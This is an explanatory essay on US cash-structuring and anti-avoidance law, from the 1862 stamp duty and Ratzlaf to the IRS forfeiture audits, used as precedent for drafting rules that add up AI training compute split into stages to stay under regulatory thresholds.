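# Anti-structuring and anti-avoidance rules as precedents for adding up split AI training compute

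## Thresholds and the problem of split transactions

Many legal duties begin only above a set amount, called a threshold. A US bank must report large cash deposits, for example, and some laws place duties on an AI developer only if training a model takes more than a certain amount of computation. Someone who wants to escape such a duty can often divide one large transaction into several small ones. Legislatures and courts have responded with bans on splitting (anti-structuring rules), rules that add the pieces back together (aggregation rules), and doctrines and statutes that let a court or tax authority disregard the division (part of anti-avoidance law). The cash and tax versions are decades old, and the drafters of new rules that count AI computation face the same problem.

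The Stamp Act of 1862, an American Civil War tax, put a duty of two cents on any bank cheque for $20 or more. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Isham* (1873), Justice Hunt imagined a careful man who habitually pays $20 debts with two $10 cheques and so pays no duty. The Court saw no fraud in this: "He has the legal right to split up his evidences of payment."

The case itself concerned a different device, the printed drafts of $1 to $10 with which the Iron Cliffs Company paid its workers at an ore mine in Negaunee, Michigan. Its superintendent, Isham, signed the drafts, and its treasurer in New York honoured them. The company issued about $100,000 worth a year, and they circulated as local money because fresh currency had to travel 120 miles by stagecoach. The law exempted drafts of $10 or less from stamp duty unless they were drawn on a bank. The government argued that these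 were really promissory notes, which required a five-cent stamp, because the same company both issued and paid them. The Court held that stamp duty depended on the form and face of the instrument, whatever the outside facts. Otherwise, a shopkeeper offered a draft would have to find out who stood behind each name on it, and could lose the whole sum by making a mistake, because an understamped draft was void.

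The 1864 schedule that governed Isham's drafts taxed bank cheques of any amount at two cents, so splitting a payment into two cheques no longer avoided the tax but raised it from two cents to four. Abolishing the threshold is the surest way to prevent splitting, but it also means taxing every small cheque.

People can gain by splitting a transaction when a burden jumps at a threshold instead of rising with the amount. The 1864 schedule also included a duty that rose with the amount. Promissory notes were taxed at five cents for each $100 or part of $100, so the duty on one $200 note was ten cents, the same as on two $100 notes. If a duty instead applies only above an amount T, a person with a total of X can avoid it by dividing X into X/T pieces, rounded up, and will want to do so whenever the extra pieces are less trouble than the duty. Writing extra cheques takes little effort, and splitting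 a gift can take only a night's wait. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a case about split cash transactions, repeats the cheque example and adds one of taxpayers who gave $10,000 on 31 December and another $10,000 the next day, keeping each gift within that year's exemption.

Legislatures keep using thresholds because many duties cannot be scaled down. A firm must file a whole report or none, and a whole report is a heavy demand on a small firm.

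### Training compute

AI thresholds are based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. During training, a developer runs large amounts of data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside it, called parameters or weights. Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, in the number format that computers use for fractions and very large values. The total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is the number of operations it performs per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article written for lawyers, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled.

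*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives a worked example. One Nvidia A100 chip, running at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, 10,000 chips would take about a year to perform 10^26 FLOP, at a cost the paper estimates at roughly $70 million.

Regulators cannot measure a model's danger directly before the model exists, but they can get a figure for its training compute. The developer can estimate it while planning the run, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's design or data. Compute is also related to risk. More compute tends to lower a model's loss (the error in its predictions), lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring greater risk. All three links are loose, so Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk and recommend it only as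 a first filter, to pick out the models that deserve a closer look.

The links have loosened since they wrote. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue that a growing share of capability comes from outside the trained base model, for instance from extra computation while the model is answering or from software tools built around it. In one of their examples, a new technique for using more computation on each answer brought a small open model, Qwen3-4B, level with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. A very large training run can also bring less improvement than expected. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI's Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any model before it but was not markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. Goemans and colleagues would keep rules aimed at models and add others. Still, a developer who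 slips under a compute threshold has not necessarily built anything dangerous, which limits how much trouble an aggregation rule is worth.

Heim and Koessler list resistance to circumvention among the advantages of compute as a regulatory measure, because a developer who uses less of it gets a weaker model. That is a good argument about developers who cut their compute, but it doesn't cover splitting, which lowers the legal count while the finished model still benefits from all the compute used.

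### A training run in four stages

Suppose a law applies to any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A developer trains a model in four stages of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, each starting from the weights saved by the previous stage. The training uses 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in total, which is 20% over the threshold, but each stage uses only 30% of the threshold amount.

These are realistic quantities. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* estimates that 10^26 FLOP is about five times the compute used to train GPT-4, so each stage uses about 1.5 times as much as GPT-4's entire training. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks training compute, estimates that the largest known training run, Grok 4's, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Splitting a run of that size into five stages would be enough to avoid a law that applied its threshold to each stage separately.

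*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) defines compute structuring as splitting or modifying computing work to avoid regulation. The term comes from finance, where structuring means breaking up transactions so that no report is filed. Seferis and Fist consider splitting the work into sequential stages the most straightforward and affordable form, because the technical work stays almost the same and only the logistics change. For example, the developer might run each stage through a different cloud account or provider.

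*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) had already compared split training runs with structuring in finance, and expressed fairly little concern about them. It argued that each new generation of models needs roughly ten times the compute of the last, so a developer evading a threshold set just above today's models would have to split the work among more than ten providers. This assumes that each provider hosts only one piece, but a single provider could host every stage in turn if nobody adds them together. A developer whose total compute is only a fifth above the threshold, as in the example, also needs only two pieces.

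Adding up the compute does not show why the developer worked in stages. Four stages could be a scheme to stay under 10^26 FLOP, or they could equally be ordinary product development, with one release and three later improvements. Developers often continue training a model they already have. Fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower data, always starts from an existing model, and Heim and Koessler point out that developers and their customers fine-tune the same model many times.

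### What an aggregation rule has to settle

An aggregation rule determines which separate pieces are added together before the total is compared with the threshold. Its drafters have to choose which activity counts, whose counts, over what period, and whether purpose matters.

Specialists in AI compute disagree about which activities should count. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, the main large run. They say fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 per cent, so measuring again after every round would be a heavy burden for little gain. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count all the compute the developer uses on the way to the final system. Their main worry is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget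 of $6 million leaves out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, one of its teachers. The wider count looks safer for split training, because under a pretraining-only rule the four-stage developer could call the first stage pretraining and the other three something else. The 1 per cent figure also looks out of date, since Goemans and colleagues describe the training that follows pretraining as increasingly resource-intensive from late 2024 onwards.

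If four companies each run one stage of training, a threshold rule has to specify whose activity counts. Casper and colleagues treat legal entities in a formal partnership as a single developer. This stops companies with a signed agreement from avoiding the threshold by publishing a half-trained model for the next company to continue training. It would not cover companies that have only an unwritten understanding.

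The right counting period depends on how long the activity takes. The gift tax counted gifts by calendar year, so a donor could defeat it by giving part just before midnight on December 31 and the rest just after. US cash reporting rules add up transactions within a single day, which is far too short for AI training. Seferis and Fist estimate that a typical frontier run takes about 100 days and assume that few developers would let one last more than 18 months. Casper and colleagues would normally leave openly available components out of the count, but suggest an exception for those that the developer itself released within about six months before the new project began. A longer period catches more developers who are willing to wait between stages to stay under the threshold, but it also counts older models that they built for unrelated reasons.

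A rule may add the pieces together only if someone split them to stay under the threshold, or it may count everything and then exempt some work because of its purpose. Casper and colleagues propose such an exemption for activities undertaken only to reduce risks to society, such as filtering child sexual abuse material out of training data. They would require the developer to justify each exemption in a report that an auditor can check, because work that makes a model more capable is easy to present as safety work.

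### Legal responses and states of mind

A legislature can ban splitting transactions for certain purposes, as the United States does for cash transactions above $10,000. The government then has to prove the purpose. Under a fixed aggregation rule it doesn't, because the result depends on facts such as dates and ownership. But a fixed rule is rigid, so it covers innocent transactions that fit its terms and misses deliberate splitting that falls just outside them.

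The law can also leave the pieces formally separate and let a court or an authority treat them as one afterwards. The U.S. Supreme Court declined this power in 1873 because people who rely on a document need to be able to tell their legal position from the document itself. That reason still has some force. A company that buys an AI model and builds on it is in a similar position to the shopkeeper, since it cannot tell from the weights how many operations went into them, but the developer who ran all four stages does not have that excuse.

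Lawyers distinguish avoidance, which reduces a legal burden through arrangements that the wording of the law permits, from evasion, which breaks the law, usually by concealment. The man with two $10 cheques avoids the stamp duty. If he wrote one $20 cheque and put a forged stamp on it, he would be evading the duty. Likewise, a developer who openly trains in four stages avoids a law that applies to each stage separately, while a developer who files a false total evades it. Statutes do not always use the terms this way. The US cash law forbids splitting transactions "for the purpose of evading" a bank's duty to report, although a customer who really stays below the threshold leaves the bank with nothing to report. Without the ban, such splitting would be avoidance, and an anti-structuring law works by making it an offence.

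Bans on splitting transactions depend on distinctions between purpose, intent, knowledge and motive, which everyday speech blurs. In *Ratzlaf*, the U.S. Supreme Court imagined a shopkeeper who takes $9,500 in cash to the bank twice a week instead of making one weekly trip with more than $10,000. Her purpose is to keep the bank from filing a report. Her intent is her deliberate choice to divide the cash, although "specific intent", as the dissenting justices noted, generally means much the same as purpose. Her knowledge is what she is aware of, and it matters whether she knows only that banks report large sums or also that splitting them is a crime. Her motive is the reason she wants to avoid the report, which is to lower her chance of a tax audit. Other people in the Court's examples have the same purpose but different motives, such as fear of burglars or a wish to hide their wealth from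 a former spouse.

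## The crime of structuring cash transactions

The US ban on splitting cash transactions protects a reporting duty that falls on banks. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and the Treasury's regulations, a bank must file a currency transaction report (CTR) when a customer deposits, withdraws or exchanges more than $10,000 in cash. The Act also let the Treasury require a report from the customer, but the Treasury chose not to, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Ratzlaf*. Customers who split a large sum therefore broke no reporting duty of their own. If they spread it over several days or banks, the banks broke no duty either, because each bank adds up only the cash it knows one customer has moved in a single business day.

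Prosecutors at first charged such customers under general criminal statutes, such as the one against concealing a material fact from a federal agency. The courts of appeals disagreed about whether these statutes applied. In *Tobon-Builes* (1983), the defendant had bought some 21 cashier's cheques (cheques that a bank draws on its own funds) with about $185,200 in cash, each for less than $10,000 and under various names. The court held that he could be guilty of concealment even though he had no duty to report anything. In three cases from 1985 and 1986, other judges found either that customers had no duty to avoid splitting transactions or that they could be liable for only a few forms of it.

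Congress expressly outlawed structuring cash transactions in October 1986 by adding section 5324 to title 31 of the U.S. Code. It was concerned about the laundering of drug money, according to *Structuring*, a page in the Justice Department's manual for prosecutors.

### What the statute forbids

Section 5324 of the U.S. Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, bars anyone acting "for the purpose of evading the reporting requirements" from causing a bank to omit a required report, causing it to file one with a material omission or misstatement, or structuring a transaction. Attempting any of these is also an offense, as is helping someone else to structure. Congress later added matching bans for cash payments to ordinary businesses and for cash that crosses the border.

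Causing a bank to miss a required report and structuring are separate offences, although the customer may do almost the same thing in both. In *United States v. Zayas*, Judge Geraghty (2025) imagines a customer who withdraws $9,000 on each of Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. The bank never has to file a report, so the offence is structuring. A second customer withdraws the same three sums from three branches of one bank on a single Monday, and the bank's computer links them. The bank must now report the $27,000, and the customer has tried to make it miss that required report. Some courts call the first version "perfect structuring" and the second "imperfect structuring".

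Zayas had received $25,000 from an 87-year-old woman whom a caller had tricked into believing that her grandson needed money after a car accident. Within a day he withdrew $8,000, $8,100 and $8,500 at three branches of Wells Fargo. Two of the withdrawals were on the same business day and totaled $16,600, so the bank had to file a report. The jury acquitted him of money laundering but convicted him of trying to prevent the report, and the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, upheld the conviction in 2025.

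Congress did not define "structure". After banks complained, the Treasury supplied a definition in 1989, which survives nearly word for word in current federal regulations at 31 CFR 1010.100(xx). A person structures by carrying out or attempting cash transactions, in any amount and by any method, to evade the reports. Breaking a single sum of more than $10,000 into smaller ones is one example. The transactions may be spread over several banks or several days, and they need not exceed $10,000 at any one institution on any one day. They must involve the physical transfer of cash, so wire transfers don't count.

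The definition sets no limit on the amount, the number of days or the number of banks, so whether transactions count as structuring depends almost entirely on their purpose. The Treasury's 1989 notice, which the Office of Regulatory Activities circulated with *Treasury Clarifies Currency Reporting Rules and Defines "Structuring"* (1989), lists typical patterns. One customer learns that the bank is about to file a report and asks for part of the cash back. Another makes one deposit shortly before 2 p.m., when the bank's business day changes, and a second shortly after. A third customer deposits $8,000 on each of four days and wires the $32,000 abroad on the fifth.

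These patterns are grounds for suspicion, but they don't by themselves amount to the offence. The FFIEC's *Structuring*, part of the manual that federal bank examiners use, says that when a customer deposits $9,900 on Monday and again on Wednesday, the bank should look at the account's history and what it knows about the customer rather than assume structuring.

Banks also worried in 1989 that merely explaining the law to a customer might count as the crime of assisting structuring. The Treasury answered that a bank employee may tell a customer that the bank reports cash transactions above $10,000 and that splitting transactions to avoid the report is illegal. The employee may not advise the customer how to avoid the report. A bank that suspects structuring and deliberately refuses to look further may count as knowing about it.

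### Ratzlaf v. United States

On 20 October 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack at the High Sierra Casino in Nevada, which gave him a week to pay. He returned on the due date with $100,000 in cash and said he wanted no written report of the payment. A casino official told him that the casino had to report any cash transaction above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque for the full debt without a report. The casino provided a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks.

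The banks had to report large cash transactions too, and told him so. Ratzlaf therefore bought cashier's cheques for $9,500 each from different banks. At some banks he and his wife asked for two cheques, one each, and cancelled the purchase when they heard that the bank would file a report. He paid off $76,000 of the debt that day, the value of eight cheques. A few weeks later he gave three other people cash to buy more cheques, each for less than $10,000.

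Ratzlaf admitted that he had split the cash to avoid the banks' reports, but said in his defence that he had not known that splitting it was a crime. This was plausible for an ordinary bank customer, since the Treasury had proposed making banks tell cash customers about the ban but had withdrawn the proposal in 1989. The trial judge told the jury that such ignorance made no difference. The jury convicted Ratzlaf, the judge sentenced him to a fine and prison, and the appeals court affirmed.

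In January 1994 the Supreme Court reversed Ratzlaf's conviction by five votes to four, holding that the government had to prove he knew structuring was unlawful. Section 5324 had no criminal penalty of its own at the time. The penalty came from section 5322, which covered the whole group of reporting laws and punished only a person "willfully violating" them. Justice Ginsburg, writing for the majority, reasoned that "willfully" had to require something more than the purpose of evading a report, which section 5324 already required. The government's lawyer had conceded at the hearing that the word added nothing on the government's reading. Appeals courts had also read "willfully" as requiring a purpose to disobey the law when they applied it to the other reporting duties in the group, and Ginsburg thought the word should have the same meaning for every offence that section 5322 covered.

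As a fallback, the government argued that splitting cash to dodge a report is so plainly wrong that anyone who does it acts willfully. Ginsburg replied that "currency structuring is not inevitably nefarious," and gave the examples of the shopkeeper, the depositor afraid of burglary and the man hiding his wealth from a former spouse. She also declined to rely on the 1986 committee reports because she considered the statute's text clear, and added that any real doubt about a criminal statute should favour the defendant.

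Justice Blackmun, dissenting with three colleagues, said that "willfully" in criminal law usually means that people know what they are doing, whether or not they know that it is illegal. He said the word was not redundant in section 5322, because some of the other offences in the group did not specify a mental element. Blackmun thought that earlier courts had required only knowledge of the reporting duty. A bank that knows it must file a report and does not file it necessarily knows that it is breaking the law, but a customer can know about the bank's duty without knowing that structuring is illegal. Ten of the eleven appeals courts that had considered structuring agreed with him.

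Blackmun also rejected the comparison with lawful tax avoidance. He argued that tax law uses its many thresholds partly to influence behaviour and can tolerate people who arrange their affairs around them, whereas a customer who evades a cash report deprives the government of all the information the report exists to provide. This is a good distinction, and it matters for AI because a duty to tell a regulator about a large training run is more like a cash report than a tax in this respect.

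Blackmun's reading fits the 1986 committee reports better than the majority's does. The Senate report gives the example of a person who turns $18,000 into two $9,000 cashier's cheques, at two banks or on two days, with the specific intent that the banks file no report. It says this person would be liable, without mentioning whether they knew of the ban. Blackmun predicted that the majority's reading would make prosecution "difficult or impossible in most cases". Ginsburg replied that juries could infer knowledge of the law from a defendant's conduct, as they already did for the other reporting offences.

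Events in the first months after the ruling supported Blackmun's view. The Justice Department had to drop many pending prosecutions because its agents had generally not collected evidence that defendants knew of the ban. Courts also applied the ruling to old cases, and people who had already been convicted filed large numbers of petitions.

Ginsburg had remarked that Congress could remove the requirement if it wished, and Congress did so about eight months later. On 23 September 1994, it amended section 5324 to give structuring its own criminal penalty, without the word "willfully". The change applied only to structuring. Williams argues in *The Willful Standard in Bank Criminal Statutes* that *Ratzlaf*'s stricter reading survives for other offences that still contain the word, and may well spread to further financial and regulatory crimes. A new anti-splitting rule that relies on a general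 penalty clause elsewhere in the same statute could therefore repeat the 1986 mistake of bringing in a willfulness requirement.

### What prosecutors must prove now

*United States v. MacPherson* (Raggi, 2005) lists three elements of the crime: the defendant structured transactions, knew that banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, and intended to evade that requirement. The Justice Department's *Sample Instruction* mentions only the purpose of evading the report, but the difference is slight because a person has to know about the report to try to evade it.

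William MacPherson was a New York City police officer and landlord. A person injured at one of his buildings sued him for $2.5 million, and he had no insurance against the claim. While the case was pending, he sold properties and made four large cash withdrawals totaling $220,000, apparently to keep the money out of the claimant's reach. He settled in September 2000 for $27,000. Over the next four months, he deposited $258,100 in cash at three banks on Staten Island, in 32 amounts of less than $10,000 each.

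The government did not suggest that the money came from crime, and it did not have to. It also had no direct evidence of what MacPherson knew. The trial judge set aside the jury's guilty verdict for that reason, but the Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, restored it. The deposits were strong evidence of what he knew. Twenty-three of them were for between $9,000 and $9,200, and in six weeks out of seven he visited three banks on the same day and paid $9,000 into each. Someone with no reason to stay under $10,000 would be unlikely to go to that trouble. His earlier withdrawals had also led the bank to file reports, and a bank manager testified that she always filled in the form with the customer.

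Amounts just below the threshold help the prosecution but are not essential. Raggi relied on an earlier case, *Nersesian*, in which a group spent $117,000 in cash on more than a hundred $1,000 money orders over a month. That court accepted that the defendant might not have known about the reports, but let the jury infer his knowledge from his choice of many small purchases over a few large ones.

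Deposit records do not always support an inference of intent to evade reporting. In *United States v. Taylor* (Droney, 2016), a jury had convicted a Buffalo liquor store owner on seven counts of structuring. On 9 May 2008, for example, he put $9,100 into the store's account and $2,000 into his own. But he also made deposits that the credit union had to report, including one of $15,000 four days later. Taylor argued that his records showed no pattern from which a jury could infer an intent to evade, and the Second Circuit reversed all seven convictions.

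### The Court's hypothetical depositors

After the 1994 amendment, Ginsburg's hypothetical depositors could no longer defend themselves by saying they did not know structuring was a crime.

The man who splits his deposits to keep a former spouse from learning of his wealth now commits the offence, because he knows that the bank reports large sums and he keeps his deposits small to prevent a report. His reason for wanting to avoid the report is not an element of section 5324. Ginsburg based the example on *Aversa*, a case in which property investors feared that a paper trail would reveal their cash to one investor's spouse. The man would not commit the offence if he made small deposits only because his spouse read the bank statements and would notice a large one. His purpose would then be to avoid her attention, and he would do the same if banks filed no reports.

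Under the present statute, a person who splits deposits out of fear of burglary commits a crime only if the purpose is to prevent the bank's report. Ginsburg's depositor has that purpose, fearing that the report itself will make a burglary more likely. A shopkeeper who takes cash to the bank whenever the till reaches $8,000, because she is afraid of robbers, does not have that purpose and commits no crime, even if her deposits look exactly the same on paper.

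Some older authority supports Ginsburg's depositor. In a 1992 forfeiture case that she cited, a person had deposited a large cash gift in pieces. The donor was an eccentric old woman who kept hundreds of thousands of dollars in her house, and the court thought a jury could accept her privacy and the fear of burglary as legitimate explanations. But later decisions treat that fear as irrelevant if it is a reason for preventing the report, and a depositor who relied on the 1992 case today would be taking a considerable risk.

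The law also covers the shopkeeper who deposits $9,500 twice a week to lower her risk of a tax audit. The government accepted in *Ratzlaf* that she could face prosecution under its reading of the statute unless she had a special exemption, and the 1994 amendment in effect adopted that reading. Blackmun had doubted whether the statute would apply to her. He said that people are not structuring if they have legitimate business reasons for frequent deposits or if their transactions are genuinely separate. Business reasons don't help this shopkeeper, because in Ginsburg's example she is trying to avoid the reports. It is harder to say whether her deposits are separate, because if she takes $9,500 to the bank as soon as she has earned it, she may never have more than $10,000 in hand to split.

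### When no single sum exceeds $10,000

The Washington Legal Foundation's *United States v. Sperrazza* (2016) explains that prosecutors often prove structuring by showing that the defendant held a "cash hoard" of more than $10,000 and then broke it up. The cash in Ratzlaf's shopping bag was such a hoard. Robert Sperrazza, an anaesthetist in Albany, Georgia, instead received a steady stream of small payments. He had his billing company post him his patients' cheques every week. About every ten days he cashed between 20 and 50 of them at the bank, although he could have paid them into his accounts there. The total was often more than $9,000 but never exceeded $10,000. One of his partners testified that Sperrazza had said he wanted to avoid any reports involving the tax authorities. He was hiding income from them, and the jury convicted him of tax evasion as well as structuring.

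In *United States v. Sperrazza* (2015), Sperrazza argued that the charge was defective because it did not allege that he had ever held more than $10,000 to divide. The Eleventh Circuit rejected this argument by two votes to one, reaching the same conclusion as the Seventh and Eighth Circuits had earlier. The court gave the example of a person who has $9,000 in cheques today and knows that more than $1,000 will arrive tomorrow. Cashing the $9,000 today to avoid a report is structuring, even though the person never held the full sum at once.

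The majority did require each count of structuring to include at least two transactions that together exceed $10,000, because below that total there is no report to evade. The 1986 Senate report likewise says that a person who splits $2,000 into four transactions of $500 is not evading a report. The Eleventh Circuit had already thrown out an entire indictment on this ground in *United States v. Lang* (2013, also on FindLaw). Prosecutors had charged Lang with 85 counts, one for each cheque he cashed, and no single cheque reached the threshold. Because the crime is splitting a larger sum, the transactions that make up that sum belong in one count.

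Judge Rosenbaum, who dissented on this point, thought the limit would protect hardly anyone, since the government chooses which transactions to charge and can keep adding them until they pass $10,000. She described a worker who earns $9,000 a week and deposits it in cash each time, partly to avoid reports. The government had suggested at the hearing that this would be a crime. In her view, a person can only split something that already exists, so the government should have to prove that the defendant controlled more than $10,000 at the time. She pointed out that Congress had been thinking of people who controlled that much. A 1986 House report described two people who laundered $200,000 in a day and a half by buying cashier's cheques, each for less than $10,000, at several banks.

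Rosenbaum would still have upheld Sperrazza's conviction, because on each of 28 days in 2007 and 2008 Sperrazza had deposited cash and then cashed cheques for a combined total of more than $10,000. The Justice Department's brief in *Sperrazza v. United States* (2016) opposed a further appeal. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to Feldman's case summary, *United States v. Sperrazza*.

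The majority's rule can apply to a shopkeeper who deposits $9,500 as soon as she earns it, and her guilt then depends entirely on her purpose. The rule also suits AI training better than Rosenbaum's would, because a developer never has 10^26 operations in hand to divide. The total builds up only as the chips run.

### Penalties

Structuring carries up to five years in prison, a fine, or both. The maximum prison term rises to ten years and the maximum fine doubles if the defendant was breaking another federal law at the same time or the structuring was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months. In Sperrazza's case, the doubled maximum fine was $500,000. He received three years in prison.

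Sperrazza had to forfeit $870,238.99, the whole amount he had structured. He argued that this was an excessive fine under the Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution, since he had earned the money lawfully and had eventually paid the tax. The Eleventh Circuit disagreed in *Sperrazza*, because the forfeiture was less than twice the maximum fine and he had used the structuring to hide taxable income.

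The lawful origin of money is no defence to a structuring charge, but it can reduce how much the government may take. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court refused to allow the forfeiture of $357,144 from a man who had broken a different cash-reporting rule. The money was lawful, he intended to use it to repay a lawful debt, and the maximum fine under the sentencing guidelines was $5,000.

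## How the cash structuring ban has been enforced

Juries decided whether MacPherson, Taylor and Sperrazza had structured their deposits. Many other people lost money under the structuring ban without being criminally charged, through civil forfeiture, in which the government claims the property itself. To seize a bank account, an agent normally needs a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause that the owner structured the money. If the owner contests the case, the government only has to show that structuring is more likely than not.

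The ban helps to produce an enormous number of bank reports, but the number of crimes those reports expose is much smaller, and few agencies record it. Some seizures took money from people who had an innocent reason for making small deposits, or whose only known offence was splitting their deposits.

### The Inspector General's audit

The best evidence on seizures is a 2017 report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The report, *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds*, covers fiscal years 2012 to 2015. In that period, IRS criminal investigators used civil forfeiture in 649 investigations based mainly on structuring and seized $130.6 million. By the end of September 2015, the government had kept $57.5 million and returned $43.7 million. Most of the rest was still being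 processed.

TIGTA took a random sample of closed investigations with seizures in fiscal years 2012 to 2014, and reviewed 301 of the 431 that qualified. Its auditors read the records the IRS would release, including warrant applications, interview notes and settlements. In 23 cases they could not tell where the money came from. In 252 of the other 278 (91%), they found no evidence that the money came from a crime or that the owner was committing one, apart from the alleged structuring. Five in six of these cases involved businesses, typically cash-heavy ones such as shops, restaurants and petrol stations.

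The investigators established tax violations in 21 of the 252 cases. In the remaining 231, the government kept $17.1 million.

These figures don't show that all 231 owners were honest. In most of the 231 cases, TIGTA found no evidence that the investigators had looked for a tax crime, and only five of the 301 files contained any sign of an ordinary tax audit. Thirty-nine owners told agents they had wanted to keep their transactions from the government, and one said he or she "wanted to stay off the IRS's radar." The sample also excludes criminal forfeitures and investigations still open in early 2015, where other crimes may have been more common.

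### Inferring purpose from deposits

Agents applying for warrants relied mainly on the pattern of deposits or withdrawals. TIGTA obtained usable documents for 235 cases. Agents listed transactions between $9,000 and $10,000 in 89% of them, and transactions on consecutive days in 86%. In 40% they also had evidence from bank employees, such as a teller who remembered a customer taking back some of the cash to get below the threshold. But in 29% of cases the owner had also made transactions above $10,000, as Taylor had, which suggests that avoiding reports was not always a concern.

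Agents interviewed the owner before the seizure in only six of these cases. The IRS said it often seized first so that the owner could not move the money. As a result, the judge who approved the warrant usually heard nothing about the owner's reasons.

Agents interviewed the owners after seizing their money, when the government still needed evidence that the owners knew about the bank's reports and meant to avoid them. TIGTA read the notes of 229 interviews. In 170 of them, agents either waited until the end to mention the seizure or did not mention it at all. Agents told only five owners about their right to remain silent. The IRS said its rules required this warning in tax investigations but not in structuring investigations.

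The interviews are also a rough test of how well a deposit pattern reveals purpose. In 141 of the 229 interviews (62%), the owner knew that large cash transactions required some kind of form and admitted deliberately staying below $10,000, which is strong evidence of the offence. The other 38% did not confirm what agents had inferred from the pattern. Some of those owners may have been lying, and some may not have been structuring.

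Fifty-four owners gave explanations that TIGTA considered realistic. Some said their insurance policies restricted how much cash they could handle, which would give them a reason to keep deposits small even if banks filed no reports. IRS procedures required agents to consider every realistic defence before the government kept the money. Agents did so in 11 of the 54 cases and did not in 19. The files for the other 24 don't show whether they did.

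TIGTA also lists 30 owners with other reasons, including personal safety, bank fees and the "hassle" of filling out forms. It treats all of these as reasonable explanations, but wanting to avoid the forms is not a defence to structuring.

The statute does not permit seizing the insured shopkeeper's money, because she was not trying to evade a report. Seizing lawfully earned money from someone who admits evading the reports was legal at the time, but it did little to disrupt criminal enterprises, which was the forfeiture programme's stated aim. The $17.1 million includes money from both kinds of owner, and the audit gives no separate totals.

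### Settlements without a ruling

Courts had little chance to correct these mistakes. Only one owner in the 301 cases took a civil forfeiture to judgment, and she won because the government had missed a 90-day filing deadline. Most owners who contested a seizure settled. A lawsuit was expensive, and the facts that supported the forfeiture could also support a felony charge. In at least 37 settlements, the government agreed not to prosecute. TIGTA could not determine whether officials had raised the possibility of charges solely to win the civil case.

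Similar facts led to very different settlements. A car dealership said it kept its deposits below $10,000 as a routine business practice. The government seized about $262,000 and returned nothing. According to the evidence, a gun dealer handled by the same IRS field office had split $940,000 in deposits to avoid a tax audit. Agents seized $500,000 and returned $450,000. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration concluded that results depended less on the facts than on how much risk and legal expense an owner would tolerate.

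Nine of the cases ended in criminal charges against legal businesses and their owners, although TIGTA found no unlawful conduct other than structuring. The businesses included water parks, pharmacies and dealers in coins and stamps.

TIGTA points to the "quick hit" approach, which some prosecutors' offices promoted, as a reason investigators pursued so many cases like these. Agents spotted a pattern, seized the money, negotiated a settlement and moved on to the next case. State, local and other federal agencies that helped with an investigation could also ask for up to 80% of the proceeds, and by September 2015 they had received approval for $25.3 million of the $57.5 million forfeited. TIGTA does not say that this influenced the choice of cases, but it gave agencies little reason to prefer long investigations of serious criminals.

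### The limits of 2014 and 2019

On 17 October 2014 the IRS adopted a policy of no longer seizing lawfully earned money for structuring alone, unless a senior official approved the seizure because of exceptional circumstances. The New York Times reported on the seizures eight days later, and the Justice Department announced a similar policy in March 2015.

Investigations with civil seizures for structuring fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 in 2015, and the amount seized fell from $31.8 million to $6.2 million. The number of investigations had already been falling from 241 in 2012, but less steeply, so the policy was probably the main cause of the 2015 drop. TIGTA checked all 28 investigations with civil or criminal seizures in fiscal year 2015 and considered the government's actions inconsistent with the policy in five of them. In three more, it found no evidence that the seizure complied.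 The IRS had not yet defined "exceptional circumstances".

In its reply to the audit, the IRS accepted five of the nine recommendations and part of a sixth. It had already sent about 1,861 letters inviting owners to ask for their money back, and had received 454 petitions. But it disagreed with TIGTA that it should return the $17.1 million, correctly arguing that structuring is illegal whatever the source of the money. TIGTA answered that people who had once faced possible prosecution might be reluctant to contact the government again, so the IRS should simply return the funds. The IRS also rejected a proposal for more consistent settlements, saying that it did not control decisions by prosecutors and courts.

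An agency can reverse its own policy, but Congress put a similar limit into law with the Taxpayer First Act of 2019. The IRS may now seize property for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner structured it to conceal a violation of some other criminal law or regulation. It must try to notify the owners within 30 days. If an owner asks for a hearing in time, the IRS must return the property unless a court promptly finds probable cause to believe that the money was structured and has the required link to another offence.

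The Act restricts only the IRS. Congress left the broad criminal ban on structuring unchanged and narrowed the remedy that had caused the most trouble. Drafters of a compute rule could likewise add up training runs broadly and reserve severe penalties for developers who were hiding another violation.

### What the reports yield

The seizures were a side effect of a law meant to protect the supply of banks' cash reports (CTRs), so the case for the ban depends largely on what investigators learn from those reports. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, counts more than 167 million CTRs in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. Over that decade, law enforcement agencies accessed about 5.4% of them through the government's main search portal. Some agencies also keep copies on their own systems. GAO found that, with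 those copies included, agencies accessed less than 3% of the decade's reports in 2023.

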